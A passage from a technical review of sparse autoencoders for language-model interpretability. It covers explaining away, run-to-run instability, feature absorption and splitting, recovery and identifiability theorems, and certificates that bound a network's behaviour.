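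Vafaii and colleagues instead update all the features repeatedly, in a method they call BeFOND. Each feature i is on or off, and the method estimates the probability rᵢ that it is on. In the basic version with noise of variance 1, when the updates settle,

log [rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ)] = (prior log-odds) + dᵢ · (y − Σ rⱼdⱼ) − ½‖dᵢ‖²,

where dᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all the other features. Each feature therefore has to account for what the others leave unexplained on average. This is Ghahramani's mean-field update, applied to on/off causes, and it has the same weakness. For the half-wet roof, the best such solution chooses either rain or the sprinkler, although the two are equally probable.

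BeFOND also changes the dictionary's learning rule. Under ordinary gradient descent, a feature active in one token in 10,000 receives updates that are on average 100 times smaller than those for a feature active in one in 100. BeFOND's rule largely removes this disadvantage, and removes it entirely under some simplifying assumptions.

In tests with known features, BeFOND recovered more of the dictionary than the autoencoders did, and its advantage grew as the directions overlapped more. Removing the competition between features reduced recovery most when the overlap was large, which is good evidence that explaining away caused part of the improvement.

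Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary of 524,288 features. They measured how accurately a classifier could detect a concept from one feature, and how well they could change one attribute, such as a city's country, without changing others. BeFOND scored 78.9% on the first test and 82.7% on the second. Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU autoencoders, scored 77.4% and 75.6%, after training on 160 times as many tokens. Part of the difference might come from preprocessing, because BeFOND used rescaled activations and Gemma Scope didn't. BeFOND needs more computation per token.

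An ordinary mean-field method scored only 75.1% and 68.5% on the same tests. So an encoder that explains away doesn't guarantee good features, and the learning rule seems to matter at least as much.

### Different runs, different features

Paulo and Belrose found that training the same autoencoder twice can produce different features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) cite this result in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* and add that even two autoencoders with the same dictionary can assign very different codes to the same input.

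Suppose, for example, that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and the activation vector is (2, 1). The vector equals 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, or 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the diagonal. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the vector perfectly, so the training objective of a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 does not distinguish between them. A penalty on total activity would favour the second code, which has a total of 2.41 instead of 3, even if the first code gave the true causes.

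The disentanglement models of Locatello and colleagues also depended on their starting points, because they had no sparsity to rule out mixtures of the causes. Sparse autoencoders depend on theirs because they have more directions than dimensions, so one vector can have several sparse descriptions.

Some changes to the method make the results more stable. Fel and colleagues proposed *archetypal* autoencoders, which require each direction to be a weighted average of data points. According to Nelson and colleagues, this makes dictionaries more similar from run to run. Their own method allows negative activities, so that a concept and its opposite can share one direction. They report better stability and lower reconstruction error for the full method.

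The instability may also be concentrated in some features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a larger dictionary should keep the common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the outputs of two models that turn whole texts into vectors. In dictionaries of about 4,000 features, about 70% had a match in every larger dictionary. Pairs of autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal components analysis usually produced no shared features and never more than 15%.

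These results are strong evidence against the view that the features are mostly accidents of training. They are weaker evidence that the features are the true causes, because a method can consistently merge causes that always occur together, like the two people who walked side by side.

### Features that merge or split

A concept in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, a feature for cities might become separate features for European and Asian cities. In a related failure called *absorption*, a general feature fails to activate on some examples because a more specific feature represents the general concept there instead.

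The sparsity penalty can produce absorption even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose "city" has the direction (1, 0) and what is specific to Paris has the direction (0, 1). A text about Paris has the vector (1, 1), because Paris is a city. The correct code uses both features, for a total activity of 2. But if the second feature's direction changes to the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), that feature can reconstruct the vector by itself with an activity of only 1.41, as in the earlier example of an image patch. The city feature is then off for texts about Paris but still on for texts about other cities.

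This resembles the problem with the torso of Donoho and Stodden's swimmer, since "city" is present in every text about Paris and no text requires the Paris direction by itself. The problem is worse in one respect for the sparse autoencoder, because the wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one, while the swimmer's correct and contaminated templates had the same loss.

Assuming too few active features can also cause merging. Suppose two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both active in 80 of 100 vectors, and each is active alone in 10. A TopK autoencoder with two directions and k = 1 has to represent each vector with only one direction. With the correct dictionary, the squared error is 1 for each of the 80 mixed vectors, or 80 in total. Replacing one direction with the diagonal reduces the total error to 5. With k = 2, the correct dictionary has no error. IODINE merged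 objects in a similar way when it had too few slots.

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka autoencoders to reduce such problems. These autoencoders have nested dictionaries, each of which is the first part of the next larger one and has to reconstruct the activations by itself. A city feature in the smallest dictionary has to cover Paris, because the Paris feature is only in a larger dictionary. In the comparison by Vafaii and colleagues, the Matryoshka autoencoder detected concepts from single features about as well as Gemma Scope, but an autoencoder without nesting was better at changing one attribute without changing others.

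Peng and colleagues found that larger dictionaries can also undo some splitting. They looked for features at different levels of three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and species. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew and then returned in still larger dictionaries. At every level, recovery was best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features. Their theory predicts this only if the assumed number of active features is suitable, although their simulations suggest it needn't be exactly right.

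How much these failures matter depends on how the dictionary is used. Someone looking for unexpected concepts in a model can treat the features as suggestions and test each one separately, so a dictionary can be useful even if another run would have produced different features. But if someone wants to confirm that a model has no feature for deception, not finding one in the dictionary is weak evidence, because another feature might have absorbed it or the training run might have missed it.

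### Transformers with known causes

Most tests with known causes give the autoencoder artificial vectors that are already sums of directions, so they can't show whether a real network represents its causes in that form. To test this, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on sequences whose causes they had chosen (*Transformers learn factored representations*).

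Five hidden processes ran in parallel. At each step, three of them each produced one of three symbols and the other two each produced one of four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination was a single token with an arbitrary number, so the token didn't show that it had five parts. The network only had to predict the next token.

To predict well, the network has to track the probability of each state of each process. For a process with three states, this takes two numbers, because the three probabilities add up to 1. The network could represent the five processes separately in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or represent the probability of every combination of states in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

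After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the activations. The joint representation would have needed 135 to do the same. The main network had only 120 dimensions, which might have ruled out the joint representation, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, the five sets of activations needed 14 dimensions in total if counted separately and 12 if combined. The network had therefore represented each process in its own, nearly perpendicular subspace.

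This setup resembles the factorial hidden Markov models of Ghahramani and Jordan, except that each token identifies the symbol from every process. The processes are therefore not alternative explanations for the token, and representing them separately loses no information.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. An unlikely token might now be noise, and this possibility affects what the network should infer about all five processes at once. Neither the separate representation nor mean field can express that dependence. The networks still learned the separate representation first, within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to it with 20% noise, but with more noise they gradually used more dimensions and predicted better.

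These results are encouraging for the idea that networks represent independent causes separately, but less so for sparse autoencoders. Each process was active at every step rather than rarely, and its state corresponded to a point in a plane rather than a strength along one direction. A sparse autoencoder would need several directions to cover each plane, and nothing in its loss function would group them. Shai and colleagues used their knowledge of the processes to find the planes, and they note that finding them without that knowledge will require new tools.

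The networks trained with more noise also suggest that some features don't combine additively. Information about how the processes depend on one another can't be written as a sum of separate parts, one for each process. An autoencoder could still represent it by giving every combination of states its own direction. With five three-state processes, that would take 243 directions instead of 15, for the same reason that a mixture model needs nine templates instead of six for Saund's pictures.

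## Guarantees for decomposing a network's activations, 2024 to 2026

Shai and colleagues could tell that their transformers had separated the five processes because they had chosen the processes themselves. With a language model there is no such list to check against, so several groups have looked for two kinds of proof instead. A recovery guarantee is a proof that a method finds the true features, given assumptions about how the activations arose. A *certificate* is a proven limit on how far one decomposition of one network can be from what the network does. It needs no assumptions about where the activations came from, but it can hold even if the features are wrong.

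### A training method with a guarantee

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, gave what they believe is the first recovery guarantee for training a sparse autoencoder. They collect the activation vectors of N tokens as the rows of a matrix X and assume that

X = HV,

where each of the n rows of V is a feature's direction and H contains the strengths, none of them negative. In their example, a model that is about to predict the word "burglary" has an activation that mixes "muddy footprint" with "broken window". There can be more features than dimensions, but four conditions must hold:

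- Each token has at most s features, where s stays fixed however large n is.
- A feature that is present isn't vanishingly weak on average.
- Among the tokens that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature is far below 1/√n.
- The directions are nearly perpendicular.

The third condition is strict. With 10,000 features, it requires the share to be far below 1%, but the share for "Paris" and "city" is 100% because "city" is present in every text about Paris.

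Chen and colleagues prove that any other factorization that also meets these conditions either has nearly the same directions or splits some of the features into several parts. They prove this by approximately inverting H. For example, the average of all the tokens that contain "muddy footprint" points almost exactly along that feature's direction, because the direction contributes to every one of those tokens, while any other feature contributes to only a few.

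This shows that the features are unique, but not how to find them without knowing which tokens contain which feature. To find them, Chen and colleagues train an autoencoder in which unit m is active when w_m · x + b_m is positive. They choose how often each unit should be active, rather than penalising activity. Every 50 training steps, they lower the bias b_m of units that are active too often and raise it for units that are almost never active. Földiák's network adjusted its thresholds in much the same way, but with the same target frequency for every unit. Chen and colleagues use ten groups of units, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%, so that the autoencoder can learn both common and rare features.

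The recovery theorem covers a simpler version with a single group, a fixed bias and randomly drawn feature directions. It also requires the features to be about equally common. With high probability, every feature vᵢ then has a unit whose weights w, scaled to length 1, satisfy

⟨w, vᵢ⟩ / ‖vᵢ‖ ≥ 1 − o(1)

after a fixed number of training steps. The term o(1) shrinks to zero as the number of features grows, so the weights end up pointing along the feature.

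The proof relies on a very large number of random units, so that for each feature at least one starts out pointing slightly towards it. Because the bias is strongly negative, this unit is active mostly on tokens that contain the feature. Each update moves the unit's weights towards those tokens, which makes it respond to the feature even more selectively.

This takes about n(1/p)^(1/h²) units, where n is the number of features, p is the share of tokens on which a unit is active and h is the typical strength of a feature. One simulation had 384 features, a p of 0.01 and three equally strong features per token, so h² was 1/3. The formula gives 384 × 100³, or 384 million units, while the simulation had 1,024.

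Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to a simplification in the proof, which makes the autoencoder's output too small to affect learning. Each unit then learns independently, and many learn the same feature. In real training, once one unit represents a feature, the reconstruction accounts for it and little error remains to make other units learn it. The proof leaves out this effect, called explaining away, which seems to make the method practical.

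Another simulation, with 256 features in 48 dimensions, tested the condition on features that occur together. Recovery dropped sharply when the share approached 1/√256, or about 6%, as the theory predicts.

Chen and colleagues also trained the full version, with 66,000 units, on 100 million tokens from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. It reconstructed the activations about as well as a TopK autoencoder with the same number of active units, and better than an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. Its features matched across three training runs more often than the TopK autoencoder's. But the autoencoder with the sparsity penalty was even more consistent in three of four comparisons, so this test is little evidence that the guarantee caused the consistency.

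### When two training runs must agree

Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder identifiable if two training runs must produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the features. This definition doesn't refer to the true features, so anyone can measure the agreement between runs on a real network. Agreement is necessary for recovering the true features, since two runs that disagree can't both be right, but it isn't sufficient, because both could make the same mistake.

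They first show that, for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs every input equally well but activates different features for some inputs. Their construction has two pairs of directions in the same plane, so either pair can produce any point in the plane. The earlier dictionary with two codes for the vector (2, 1) has the same problem. Learning the same dictionary every time therefore does not guarantee that the same features activate for a given input.

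To rule this out, they use the *restricted isometry property*, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for sparse codes z, with δ below 1. In the example, the two codes for (2, 1) differ by (1, 1, −1.41). This difference has a squared length of 4, but the dictionary turns it into zero, so the property fails.

Checking every combination is hopeless. With 4,096 directions and codes of 40 features, the difference between two codes can involve 80 features, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose them. Nelson and colleagues require the property only for sets of features that are active in some pair of inputs that actually occur. They also assume that every feature appears in two inputs that have no other feature in common, and that the strengths vary enough. If two autoencoders meet these conditions and reconstruct every input with an error of at most ε, then

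‖dᵢ − sᵢd′ᵢ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ε_z,

once the features of the second autoencoder are in matching order. Here dᵢ and d′ᵢ are the matched directions, sᵢ is 1 or −1, and z and z′ are the codes. Both bounds go to zero as ε does.

The geometry is easiest to see when each input uses two features and the space has three dimensions. Inputs that use features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and inputs that use features 1 and 3 lie in another. These planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. If a second autoencoder also reconstructs these inputs accurately, it must have nearly the same two planes, and therefore nearly the same line.

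After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues rewrote the proof, with help from GPT-6 Astra, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They found that their original assumption about the variety of strengths was too weak, and had to strengthen it and repair the proof.

The theorem also requires far more accurate reconstructions than real autoencoders provide. For inputs of length 1 and codes of 40 features, its condition on ε allows an error of at most about 0.007, even with the most favourable values for everything else. The lowest mean squared error that Nelson and colleagues report for Pythia-160M, a small language model, is 0.148, or a typical error of 0.38. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that those runs agree, although they might.

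To measure agreement, they matched the features from two runs and divided the number active in both by the number active in either. If each run activates 40 features and they share 23, the score is 23/57, or 0.40:

| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Also a penalty for breaking the isometry property | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
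| Also a five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The synthetic data suit the new versions because the true strengths can be negative, which the standard autoencoder can't represent with a single direction. On both real networks, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect the remaining problem is mostly optimisation, with several good solutions available and different training runs reaching different ones.

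### What a small dictionary should contain

Nobody knows how many features a language model uses, so any dictionary might be too small. Peng and colleagues asked what such a dictionary would contain if activations really are sums of a fixed set of features, which they call atomic. They assume that

f(x) = Az(x)

for every text x, where A has M directions and z(x) has at most K positive strengths. They also assume that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ above zero and every v with up to 2K nonzero entries. This is the lower half of the isometry property, and it ensures that an activation has only one code with K features.

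Suppose also that every combination of K features occurs, with enough variety in their strengths. Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary of this kind can then describe every activation exactly with fewer than K features per text. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K features for some texts. With 1,000 features and K = 5, a dictionary with 999 directions would need at least ten features for some texts.

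The proof links each atomic direction to every direction that a rival dictionary uses to reconstruct it. If the rival always uses fewer than 2K features, each atomic direction can be paired with a different rival direction linked to it, so the rival must have at least M directions.

The assumption about combinations is hard to satisfy. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five features from 1,000, and some of them, such as those that include Paris without "city", may not make sense in any text. Donoho and Stodden needed every combination of limb positions for the same reason, but their swimmer had only 256.

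The main result concerns a dictionary that is too small. Suppose it has m directions and codes of the right size K, and its average squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Rank the atomic features from most to least common, and let T(m) be the total frequency of all those after the m-th. The dictionary then contains a close match for any feature whose frequency pᵢ satisfies

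pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The proof intersects the spaces that different groups of features span, as in the example with two planes.

The number of features this guarantee covers depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. If frequency is proportional to 1/rank², the condition holds up to a rank of about √(m/C). Even if C were only 1, the theorem would guarantee recovery of only the 362 most common features with a dictionary of 131,072 directions. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share, and Peng and colleagues think a stronger theorem is possible.

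This result assumes that no feature always comes with another. A further theorem allows families in which a parent feature is active whenever one of its two children is. It guarantees that the dictionary finds when each feature is active, but not its direction, because

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c)a_p + z_c(a_c − λa_p)

for any λ, where p is the parent and c is the child. In the earlier example of absorption, "city" has the direction (1, 0), Paris has (0, 1), and both have strength 1. Setting λ = −1 gives Paris the direction (1, 1) and turns "city" off.

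Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent. If Paris had strength 2 and "city" had strength 1, the same change would give "city" a strength of −1, which the model doesn't allow. So the theorem rules out absorption only if real child features are sometimes stronger than their parents.

They also compared two dictionaries of 131,072 features, each from a different embedding model. About 11,000 features in each had a match in the other with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. This suggests that many features reflect the texts and not just the quirks of one network, though most had no match even at the lower threshold.

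One of the general features that disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and later returned was the one for words beginning with "a". It did not disappear when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest ones. Choosing the wrong number of active features could therefore explain some of the splitting.

### The assumptions on real activations

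None of these theorems requires the features to be fully independent, as independent component analysis does. Their other assumptions have only partial support from real networks:

| Assumption | Where the theorems use it | Evidence from real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are sums of feature directions | All three papers, though Nelson and colleagues allow a small error | Mean squared errors of 0.15 to 0.24 for inputs of length 1 |
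| Few features are active at once | All three; Peng and colleagues also need the right number | Allowing too few seems to split general features |
| Active directions don't overlap too much | All three, in different forms | A penalty reduced the average violation on Pythia from 0.183 to 0.114, where 0 is ideal |
| No feature always comes with another | All three, except the theorem on families | Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in one dictionary |
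| The dictionary size is known | Not needed, but Chen and colleagues need a very large number of units | About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger one |
| Training finds a good solution | Chen and colleagues prove it for a simplified method; the others assume it | Runs on the same data still activate different features |

The parent–child pairs are the clearest sign of a mismatch between the theorems' assumptions and the model's features. If the pairs are real features of the model, general and specific features often occur together, which most of these theorems assume does not happen. Nelson and colleagues' condition applies to the learned codes, so two autoencoders could satisfy it by both absorbing the "city" feature into the "Paris" feature, and they would then agree on the wrong features.

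The error in the first row could also come from a dictionary that is too small or an encoder that chooses the wrong features, so it doesn't by itself show that activations aren't sums. Telling these explanations apart would require a better dictionary or search, but Nelson and colleagues found that reducing the error can make the features less stable.

### Certificates for a particular network

A certificate can avoid these assumptions by starting from the network's weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues turned explanations of small transformers into proofs that the models reach at least a certain accuracy.

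For example, suppose a transformer reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. Running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves its exact accuracy but doesn't explain how it works. With 20 numbers, there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, too many to run.

Suppose a researcher has found that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it. The proof can check this mechanism on each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers, then put an upper limit on the effect of everything else in the network. If the mechanism gives the right answer a lead of 3 and everything else can reduce that lead by at most 2, the network must be right. If that limit were 4, the proof couldn't guarantee the answer, even if the network gets it right. A better explanation leaves less of the network to cover with this crude limit, so the proof can be shorter or the guaranteed accuracy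 higher.

This is difficult to apply to larger networks because small unexplained effects add up. Suppose 100 of them each change the result by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, the total is typically around 0.1, but a proof that doesn't assume anything about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. Each further layer can magnify that bound.

One could construct a similar certificate for a sparse autoencoder. Suppose its reconstruction of every activation is within ε of the original, and the later layers magnify differences by at most a factor of L. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction then changes each output score by at most Lε, so the network's top answer stays the same if its score leads the second-highest by more than 2Lε. With ε = 0.4 and L = 10, the certificate would require a lead of more than 8. It also requires a limit on the worst error, but researchers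 usually report the average error over sampled text.

Even a tight certificate of this kind would not identify the features, because it depends only on the reconstructions. In the negative result of Nelson and colleagues, two encoders produce the same reconstructions from different features, so any such certificate for one also holds for the other.

The variational bound in the image models has the same limitation. For the pixel with two possible causes, mean field gives the same valid bound whichever cause it chooses. A low variational bound can come from a bad model or from a crude approximation to the posterior. A compact proof concerns a network's outputs rather than the probability of the data, but a low guaranteed accuracy is similarly ambiguous, because the explanation may be wrong or the limits on the parts it leaves out may be crude.
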